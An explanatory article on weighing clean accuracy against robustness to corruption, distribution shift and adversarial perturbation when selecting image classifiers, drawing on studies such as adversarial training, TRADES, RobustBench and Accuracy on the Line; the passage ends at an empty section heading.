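# Trading off robustness and clean accuracy when selecting machine learning models

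## What clean accuracy and robustness measure

Machine learning models are programs that learn from examples how to turn an input into an output. A classifier is a model whose output is a category, such as a grade of disease for a photograph of the back of an eye. Developers usually train many models for one job, with different designs and settings. Someone then selects one to use, customarily by its accuracy on test examples that resemble the training examples. In use, though, the model will also receive blurred pictures, pictures from unfamiliar equipment and occasionally inputs designed to make it fail, and the model with the highest ordinary accuracy can do poorly on these. Robustness is the general term for how well a model performs under such conditions. Whoever selects a model has to decide how much weight to give robustness relative to ordinary accuracy, and needs a way to measure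 both.

### Two classifiers and a new camera

Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, trained classifiers to grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, on a five-step scale. The photographs came from three outpatient centres in São Paulo, about 65% of them from Canon cameras and the rest from a Nikon. Tang trained the classifiers and chose their settings on Canon images alone, then scored them on images from both brands using quadratic weighted kappa. This metric measures agreement with the specialists' grades and penalizes large misgradings more than small ones. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

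A gradient-boosting model (many small decision trees added together) scored 0.692 on Canon images and 0.527 on Nikon images. A support vector machine (a model that separates classes by the widest possible gap), which used higher-resolution images, scored 0.662 on Canon and 0.716 on Nikon. A developer with only Canon images would pick gradient boosting, as Tang's selection rule did. But its Canon lead may well be luck, because the 95% intervals largely overlap (0.615 to 0.765 for gradient boosting and 0.581 to 0.739 for the support vector machine), whereas the intervals for Nikon images do not overlap.

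The camera may not be the only cause, because image quality was inadequate in 18.6% of the Nikon photographs and 8.8% of the Canon ones. Tang could not separate the effect of the camera from that of image quality. The distinction hardly matters to a clinic that owns the Nikon, since it gets both the camera and the poor pictures.

A *candidate* is one trained or partly trained model, with its settings, that is up for selection, so each classifier at each resolution is a separate candidate. A *method*, such as gradient boosting, is the training procedure behind a candidate, and it may do better with other settings. Tang's gradient boosting scored 0.580 on Nikon images at a resolution of 224 pixels and 0.292 at 952, so one candidate's score is weak evidence about its method. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*,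 made the same distinction between a "pipeline" and the "predictor" it produces. They found that even changing the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a training run, could change how a predictor behaved in stress tests while its ordinary test score stayed the same.

The data must be divided in a similar way. *Validation data* are examples that developers keep out of training and use to choose among candidates. *Test data* are used only to estimate how good the chosen model is. The separation matters because the candidate that scores best on the validation data usually owes part of its score to luck. Tang also kept all of a patient's images in one partition, so that no classifier was evaluated on eyes it had seen in training. If a developer used the Nikon scores to pick the support vector machine, the Nikon images would become validation data, and the developer would need new Nikon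 images to get an unbiased estimate of its performance on that camera.

### Corruption, attack and a change of source

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs, drawn from the same source as the training data, that a model gets right. For a classifier $f$, inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$, and a data source $\mathcal{D}$, it is the probability

$$P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(x)=y].$$

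Random corruption is the mildest departure from clean data. It occurs without anyone intending harm, such as when a lens is out of focus, a sensor is noisy, or a file is over-compressed. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a standard test for it by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The natural score is the model's average accuracy over randomly drawn corruptions.

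A deliberate attacker calls for a minimum instead. The attacker looks for the particular alteration that makes this particular model fail on this particular input, so an input counts as correct only if no permitted alteration produces an error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{x':\;d(x,x')\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $d$ measures how far the altered input $x'$ is from the original, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance the attacker is allowed. *Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model still gets right when chance or an attacker perturbs them in a stated way, so it covers both the average over random perturbations and the minimum over an attacker's choices.

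A measure of robustness depends on its *threat model*, which states which perturbations count and how large they may be. In security work, a threat model also describes the adversary. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask for the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), includes the same elements. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For images, a common limit is 8/255, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

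Average-case accuracy is easy to estimate by sampling, but random trials are a poor substitute for an attack when measuring the worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that happens one time in a billion. In practice, evaluators run the strongest attacks they have. A better attack may always turn up, so the resulting robust accuracy is best read as an upper bound. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) standardised the procedure by testing models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and publishing a leaderboard that lists each model's clean accuracy beside its accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 entries under the 8/255 perturbation limit on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images.

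*Shifted accuracy* is accuracy on data from a source that differs from the training data, such as another hospital, a later year or other equipment. The formula is the same as for clean accuracy, with a different source $\mathcal{D}'$ in place of $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody designs a change of source, such as the new camera, or limits its size, and many things usually change at once. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of such shifts, includes wildlife photographs from motion-activated cameras, where a new camera changes the light, vegetation and background, as well as which animals appear and in what proportions.

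Artificially corrupted images are very easy to make, but they may not show how a model will handle a real change of source. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models, all from 2020 or earlier, under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) takes an intermediate approach, with 202,000 images made from 2,000 originals by varying real light and camera settings. Official standards will not settle which test to run. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the one international robustness standard that the EU had adopted gives only a generic overview of methods, while the right tests and thresholds depend on operating conditions.

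Accuracy also combines different kinds of error into one number. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), a glaucoma detection system still caught 95% of diseased eyes in images from a new camera, but it correctly cleared only 41% of healthy eyes, down from 93% on the original test data. Overall accuracy would still have looked respectable if most of the eyes in the new sample had been diseased.

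### Level and drop

Robustness can be scored by the *level*, which is shifted accuracy itself, or by the *drop*, which is clean accuracy minus shifted accuracy. The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model falls from 60% to 58% on the new camera and another falls from 95% to 85%. The first model is far more robust by the drop, but it makes 42 mistakes on a hundred images from the new camera, compared with 15 for the second. The extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer for every image. No corruption or attack can change its output, so its drop under perturbation is exactly zero.

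The drop has official wording on its side. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, takes over a definition of robustness as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and adds that accuracy and robustness can be in tension. There is a serious scientific argument for it too. Taori and colleagues compare a model that goes from 80% to 75% with one that goes from 90% to 76%, and they call the former more robust although it ends a point lower. Their reason is that clean accuracy confounds the comparison. A better network tends to score better everywhere, so a researcher who wants to know whether a robustness technique works has to subtract the gain that higher clean accuracy would have brought anyway. They define *effective robustness* as

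$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is clean accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is shifted accuracy, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with that clean accuracy typically reach.

Effective robustness is the right quantity for studying a technique but not for choosing a model. The same study included models that had undergone adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to make the model fail. On a test of small changes between video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But among those built on ResNet-50, a common network, shifted accuracy averaged 8.5 points lower than for ResNet-50 trained without a robustness technique. They were the worse models to install, even though they did better than their clean accuracy predicted. Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful technique to raise shifted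 accuracy as well as effective robustness.

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich also got different results from measuring error on corrupted images and measuring the drop in performance from clean images. For the first measure, they divided each network's errors on corrupted images by those of AlexNet, an early network, and multiplied by 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, a clear improvement. To measure the drop, they first subtracted each network's error on clean images. The improvement then disappeared, and they interpreted the result as a slight decline in robustness.

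Weaker models do not always have smaller drops, however. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the more accurate models lost less accuracy on newly collected versions of two standard test sets. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger models also had smaller drops on average. A small drop can therefore come from a strong model that stays accurate or a weak one that had little accuracy to lose, and only the accuracy level distinguishes them.

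Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, give this reason for reporting two scores. Their benchmark, from August 2026, concerns models that predict where road users will move next. They divide about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes so that a chosen type is missing from training and appears only in the test: scenes crowded with irrelevant road users, scenes with more latent danger, or scenes on unusual road layouts. *Quality* compares a model's errors with those of a naive baseline, which sees only the vehicle's own past path and has no map. *Stability* compares a model's errors with its own errors after an ordinary random split. In both cases the score is a ratio with the model's error underneath, so higher is better and 1 means parity. It combines results on familiar and unfamiliar scenes and averages over five error measures. Averaging the published scores over the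 three shifts gives:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive baseline | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive baseline is the least accurate predictor but ranks first in stability. On the crowded scenes, its error in final position grew by 12%, to 12.8 metres, while Wayformer's grew by 21%, to 2.9 metres. Nobody would choose the baseline for its smaller percentage increase. Its stability ranking is also uncertain, because it comes entirely from the unusual road layouts, which were mostly simple straight roads. On each of the other two shifts, at least one full model was more stable. Navarro and colleagues also trained every model only once per shift, so small differences in stability may be due to chance variation in training.

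### Four candidates

Four invented image classifiers make the choice concrete. The drop stands beside the two accuracies for comparison.

| Candidate | Clean accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 60 | 36 |
| B | 93 | 80 | 13 |
| C | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| D | 89 | 78 | 11 |

A is a *fragile candidate* because its clean accuracy is high but it loses much of that accuracy on the new camera. Developers who care only about clean and shifted accuracy have no reason to choose D, however they weigh the two, because B and C both have higher clean accuracy (93 and 90, compared with 89) and higher shifted accuracy (80 and 84, compared with 78). But D has a smaller drop than B, so a developer who ranked candidates by the drop would prefer D to B, even though B is more accurate on both cameras.

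A candidate is on the *Pareto front* if no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Here the front consists of A, B and C. Real fronts can also be small. Tang tried eight support vector machines and gradient-boosting models for retinopathy grading, and only the two from the opening case are on the front. The invented figures are assumed to be exact, but real scores have sampling error. On a test set of 1,000 images, a one-point gap in clean accuracy, like the one between C and D, could easily be due to chance.

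Moving from A to B loses 3 points of clean accuracy and gains 20 points of shifted accuracy. Moving from B to C loses another 3 points of clean accuracy and gains only 4 points of shifted accuracy. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on how much weight shifted accuracy gets.

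## How much accuracy robustness costs

Researchers have studied the loss of clean accuracy most closely in models made robust to a deliberate attacker, usually through *adversarial training*. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. After ordinary training, the network had 92.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. After adversarial training, it had 79.6% clean accuracy and 41.9% robust accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is unavoidable, and its size varies a lot with how much the attacker can change the input, the task and the training method.

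### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to make its loss $\mathcal{L}$ small. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training instead makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this as a minimization with a maximization inside it:

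$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the input and $\Delta$ is the set of changes allowed under the threat model. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change that most increases the loss of a fixed network. The developer then chooses parameters that minimize this worst-case loss, which is the outer minimization.

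Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. The training program starts from a slightly randomized copy of each image. At each step, it computes which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, moves the pixel slightly in that direction, and pulls it back if it has gone past the limit. After about ten steps, it updates the network on the altered images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training was typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, although faster algorithms were already appearing.

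Developers can recover some clean accuracy by including unaltered images in adversarial training. When Tsipras and colleagues mixed altered and unaltered images half and half, clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. Clean accuracy also falls less when the model is trained to resist a weaker attacker. With a limit of 2/255 in both training and testing, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 2.6 points.

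Zhang and colleagues turned the balance into a setting. They start from the fact that a network can fail on an input in two ways. It may misclassify the unaltered input, or it may classify the unaltered input correctly but change its answer under a permitted alteration. Robust error is therefore the sum of ordinary error and what they call boundary error, because the inputs in the second group lie close to the boundary between two answers. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

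$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(X),Y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'}\mathcal{L}(f(X),f(X'))\Big].$$

The left-hand term penalizes wrong answers on unaltered inputs $X$ with labels $Y$. The right-hand term ignores the label and penalizes any difference between the network's output on $X$ and its output on the altered input $X'$. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how much this difference counts. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at ten weights, including these:

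| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 82.9 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

As the weight rises, each point gained in robust accuracy means a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.4. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points, probably because the task is easier.

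Each row of the table is one point on a curve. In *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed tracing the whole curve for each network design. They train a design repeatedly to minimize $\xi\beta+(1-\xi)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the loss on clean data, $\beta$ is the loss under attack and $\xi$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that changes from run to run. Researchers could then compare the curves to decide which designs to start with. However, every point on a curve needs its own training run.

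A better method can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the 2017 adversarial training method under the same attack. Some of the earlier loss in accuracy was therefore due to the training method.

### A task where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argue that on some data, no training method can make a model robust without losing some accuracy, and they prove this for an artificial task. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the $d$ other features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is so small that one such feature alone is nearly useless for predicting the label.

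When $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time, while a single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label in 99.9% of cases. A developer who looks only at clean accuracy would use the average.

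Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. The attacker shifts each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label. This moves the mean of the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the average now gives the wrong label in 99.9% of cases. A change of 0.06 cannot reverse the sign of $x_1$, which is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ keeps its 95% accuracy.

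A cleverer combination of the features cannot escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$, this limit is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only $x_1$ reaches it.

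The proof works because the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Consider inputs where $x_1$ indicates one label and the weak features come from the distribution for the other. In clean data, this conflict arises when $x_1$ is wrong, which has probability $1-p$. Under attack, it arises when $x_1$ is right, which has probability $p$. The classifier has no way to tell the two situations apart. Let $q$ be the share of conflicting inputs on which it follows $x_1$, and let $r$ be the share of the remaining inputs on which it answers against both sources. Then

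$$\text{clean error}=(1-p)q+pr,\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=pq+(1-p)r.$$

Since $p$ is at least one half, robust accuracy cannot exceed $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error. This bound holds for every classifier, so more training data would not help.

Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the correct label alternates along a line in stripes as wide as the largest change the attacker can make. The attacker can therefore push any point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that always predicts the same label scores 50% on both.

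Tsipras and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that correlate weakly with the digit, while adversarial training gave weight only to strongly correlated ones. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and the resulting classifier was robust. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

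### Whether photographs force the same choice

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes do not overlap as these examples require. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, similar inputs can have different labels because of noise, and the attacker can change a weak feature by the full distance between the two class averages. Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. In the CIFAR-10 training data, any two images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attacker can change a pixel by up to 0.031. The margin was narrowest in SVHN, a collection of house numbers, where the separation was about three times the attacker's limit after the team removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

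If classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to $r$ by giving each input the label of the class with the nearest member. An input that an attacker has moved by at most $r$ is still within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other class.

This proves that such a classifier exists, but a developer still has to find it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the image collections they measured may not represent all the images a model could encounter. Building the classifier in their proof also requires knowing every possible member of each class. Almost any finite set of images without near-duplicates is separated in this sense, even with random labels, so separation is weak evidence that a network can learn a robust rule that works on new images. Similarly, the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues shows that some data force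 a choice between clean and robust accuracy, but not that photographs do.

Yang and colleagues' training results are more informative because they show that the loss occurs mainly on new images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 99.8% clean accuracy on the training images but only 83.5% on the test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% for ordinary training. Robust accuracy after adversarial training was about 93% on the training images, so the network had enough capacity to fit them robustly, but it fell to 43.5% on the test images.

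Yang and colleagues therefore added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorization. With TRADES at a weight of 3, dropout raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 86.4% and robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0%. The gains were larger on SVHN, where clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both accuracies rose, the original networks cannot have been on the best achievable tradeoff curve. But clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still about 7 points below that of ordinary training. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

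Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the tradeoff to limited data. They point out that the attacker's changes are supposed to be too small for people to notice, so people are already classifiers that are both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore.

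Raghunathan and colleagues also explain how correct extra data can make a model worse. Suppose the true rule is a weighted sum of three features, with weights 1, 0 and some third number. The only training example is $(0,0,1)$, which determines the third weight but not the other two. A common training principle is to use the smallest weights that fit the data, which sets the first two to 0. Adding the correctly labelled example $(1,1,0)$ shows that the first two weights sum to 1, and the smallest weights that fit are then ½ and ½. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to ½, but the error in the second rises from 0 to ½. If the second feature has more than three times the variance of the first, the model's predictions become worse on average. The altered images in adversarial training can make a model worse in the same way, even though their labels are correct.

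In this account, the damage disappears once the data are varied enough to determine all the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they used more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found almost the reverse, most clearly on MNIST. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images and lowered it only as the training set grew. Both experiments were limited by the size of existing datasets, so they don't show what would happen with unlimited data.

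Raghunathan and colleagues recommend robust self-training as a remedy. An ordinary model labels a large set of extra images, and the robust model trains on these as well as the original data. For linear regression without noise, they prove that this gives the best possible robustness with no loss of clean accuracy. The proof assumes that a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists, which Tsipras and colleagues deny for their task. In experiments on CIFAR-10, robust self-training beat plain adversarial training on both robustness and clean accuracy at every size of training set. The extra images seem to matter, because Yang and colleagues got clean accuracy of only 84% to 85% with a version that didn't use them.

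The same version came much closer to the clean accuracy of ordinary training on an easier problem. Yang and colleagues used a simplified ImageNet with a few broad animal classes and an attacker limited to about 1.3/255. Clean accuracy was 92.1%, compared with 93.5% for ordinary training, and robust accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 7.9%.

The dispute matters when a robust candidate has disappointing clean accuracy. If the drop is inherent in the data, new settings can only raise one accuracy by lowering the other. If it comes from overfitting or a shortage of data, more images or better regularization may raise both, and it would be a mistake to reject the method because of one candidate. The results with dropout and extra images suggest that at least part of the drop on standard image collections is avoidable.

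### The cost in 186 published models

*VanillaBench*, from July 2026, measures how much clean accuracy published robust models have lost in practice. It compares the 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinarily trained reference models. The models fall into four tracks, each with its own dataset and attacker. The table gives the mean gap in percentage points for three choices of reference. The last column includes only the models for which *VanillaBench* had the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained model with exactly the same network design.

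| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same or similar design | Gap to same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
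| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The measured loss of accuracy can double depending on which ordinary model a robust model is compared with. On ImageNet, the average robust model is 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but only 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same design. The second gap is the best estimate of how adversarial training affected a network's accuracy. A developer choosing a model, however, needs to compare the robust candidates with the most accurate ordinary model they could install. That model may be much less accurate than the best ordinary model, which can be too large or too slow for the job.

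The record is also a questionable standard. *VanillaBench* repeats its calculations without models that used extra training data, but the best ImageNet accuracy stays at 91.0%. That score belongs to CoCa, an image-text foundation model, so the filter probably missed its extra data. *VanillaBench* warns that the labels it filters by are imperfect.

The mean accuracy gaps between robust models and standard models of the same or a similar design range from 3.5 to 17.5 points, but the upper figure looks too high. Of the 184 matches, 94 use a proxy, a related design that stands in for one without a published accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.1% clean accuracy, which *VanillaBench* lists as 20.2 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy would then be 95.3%, the same figure that *VanillaBench* gives for it on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. Its CIFAR-100 reference for another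 network of the same family is 80.75%, which would make the gap only 5.6 points. *VanillaBench* seems to have used a CIFAR-10 accuracy in its CIFAR-100 comparison. The mean gap for exact matches, 14.0 points, avoids this problem but is based on only ten models.

In *VanillaBench*, exact matching narrows the gap only on CIFAR-100, although the abstract doesn't mention this limit. On both CIFAR-10 tracks the gap grows slightly, and on ImageNet all 30 matches were already exact. The ImageNet references come from an older training recipe, even though improved versions exist. Newer references would probably widen the measured gap. The tables are more reliable than the figure captions, one of which gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, well below the 87.5% average in the tables.

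Comparing models from different developers can hide the trade-off completely. The ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 track have a mean clean accuracy of 93.7%, about 6 points higher than the track as a whole, because they have larger networks or better training, which improve both measures. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. On this track, a hybrid of a robust and an ordinary classifier comes closest to the best ordinary model in clean accuracy, at 4.3 points below it.

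The accuracy lost to robustness has also fallen over time. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. Because all 186 models date from 2018 to 2024, the averages may overstate how much accuracy a developer would lose with a newer method.

### Fine-tuning a pre-trained model

Instead of training a network from scratch, many developers take one already trained on millions of images and fine-tune it on their own, smaller dataset. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked the clean and robust accuracy of 231 models during fine-tuning, using seven strategies and six datasets. They used no adversarial training, and their attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255.

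Robust accuracy rose at first and then fell, while clean accuracy kept improving. On Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects in 256 classes, several strategies reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Their robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400 and dropped to about 10% by the end. A developer who saves only the final model would lose the more robust earlier version.

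To compare strategies, Li and colleagues took the Pareto front of each strategy's saved versions and measured the area under it. A larger area means better combinations of clean and robust accuracy. Four of the seven strategies show the pattern:

| Strategy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit: adjusts only the bias terms | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
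| Compacter: adds small trainable modules | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Full fine-tuning: adjusts everything | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing: trains only the final layer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit's area is 81.5% above the seven-strategy average on CIFAR-10 and 75% above it on CIFAR-100. Compacter has the largest area on the other three datasets, exceeding the average by 24% on Caltech-256, 34.6% on CUB-200 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs. The paper's text attaches some of these percentages to the wrong datasets. Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and Compacter suits complex ones. The evidence for complex tasks is weaker, because Compacter's area is only 0.01 larger than BitFit's on each of the three harder datasets.

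Li and colleagues found no sign of a trade-off when the source of the pictures changed. They fine-tuned models on one style of picture, such as clip art or photographs, and tested them on other styles. Shifted accuracy rose with clean accuracy and then levelled off. Full fine-tuning did best, averaging 73%, and linear probing did worst, averaging 61%. Against an attacker, however, full fine-tuning was below average on all five datasets. A developer who expects new cameras but no attackers could therefore pick the wrong strategy by testing with attacks. Adversarial training could also be a bad choice for this developer, since it lowered the shifted accuracy of ResNet-50 models in the video-frame tests by Taori and colleagues.

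## Whether ordinary accuracy can pick out the robust model

When Li and colleagues tested models on new styles of picture, shifted accuracy mostly rose with clean accuracy. If the two always rose together, a developer could choose the model with the highest clean accuracy without weighing robustness separately. This approach fails against a deliberate attacker, who can defeat even very accurate networks. The evidence for it is much better when the data come from a new source, although there are serious exceptions.

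### Thousands of models on one line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example, to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on ordinary test data (clean accuracy) and on data from other sources (shifted accuracy). When they plotted shifted accuracy against clean accuracy, the models fell almost exactly on a rising line for many shifts. The models often lost a lot of accuracy on the new data, but they kept nearly the same ranking.

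Both axes of these plots use a *probit* scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0 because half of the curve lies below the mean, while 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2, and 99.9% becomes 3. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point can remove half of a model's remaining errors.

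A straight line on this scale becomes a curve when accuracy is plotted on an ordinary scale. For example, on a line through zero with a slope of 0.7, raising clean accuracy from 84.1% to 97.7% raises shifted accuracy from 75.8% to 91.9%. Raising clean accuracy further to 99.9% adds only about 2 points, but shifted accuracy rises by about 6. If such a line holds, small gains in clean accuracy at the top of a leaderboard are worth having.

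The table gives some of the results. R² is the share of the variation in probit-scaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version | 219 | 0.996 |
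| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks pre-trained on ImageNet | Photographs from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Photographs from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues also varied the training settings, tested networks after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and trained on as little as 1% of the images. These changes moved models along the line but not off it, with an R² of 0.99 each time. They conclude that if the shifts a developer expects follow the line, the developer can find the best model for those shifts by choosing the one that does best on clean data.

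For networks trained from scratch, the line accounts for only about half of the variation on the wildlife photographs, even though these are listed among the "precise linear trends".

A high R² can also mislead developers, who choose from a shortlist of good candidates. The CIFAR-10 collection includes very weak models, and a line that separates weak models from strong ones may be little help in ranking the strong ones. If the scatter around the line is the same everywhere and the shortlist has a tenth of the collection's spread in clean accuracy, an R² of 0.99 across the collection falls to about 0.5 within the shortlist, and an R² of 0.94 falls to about 0.14. These figures are rough because some of the scatter is only sampling error in the test scores.

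### Why the points line up, and when they scatter

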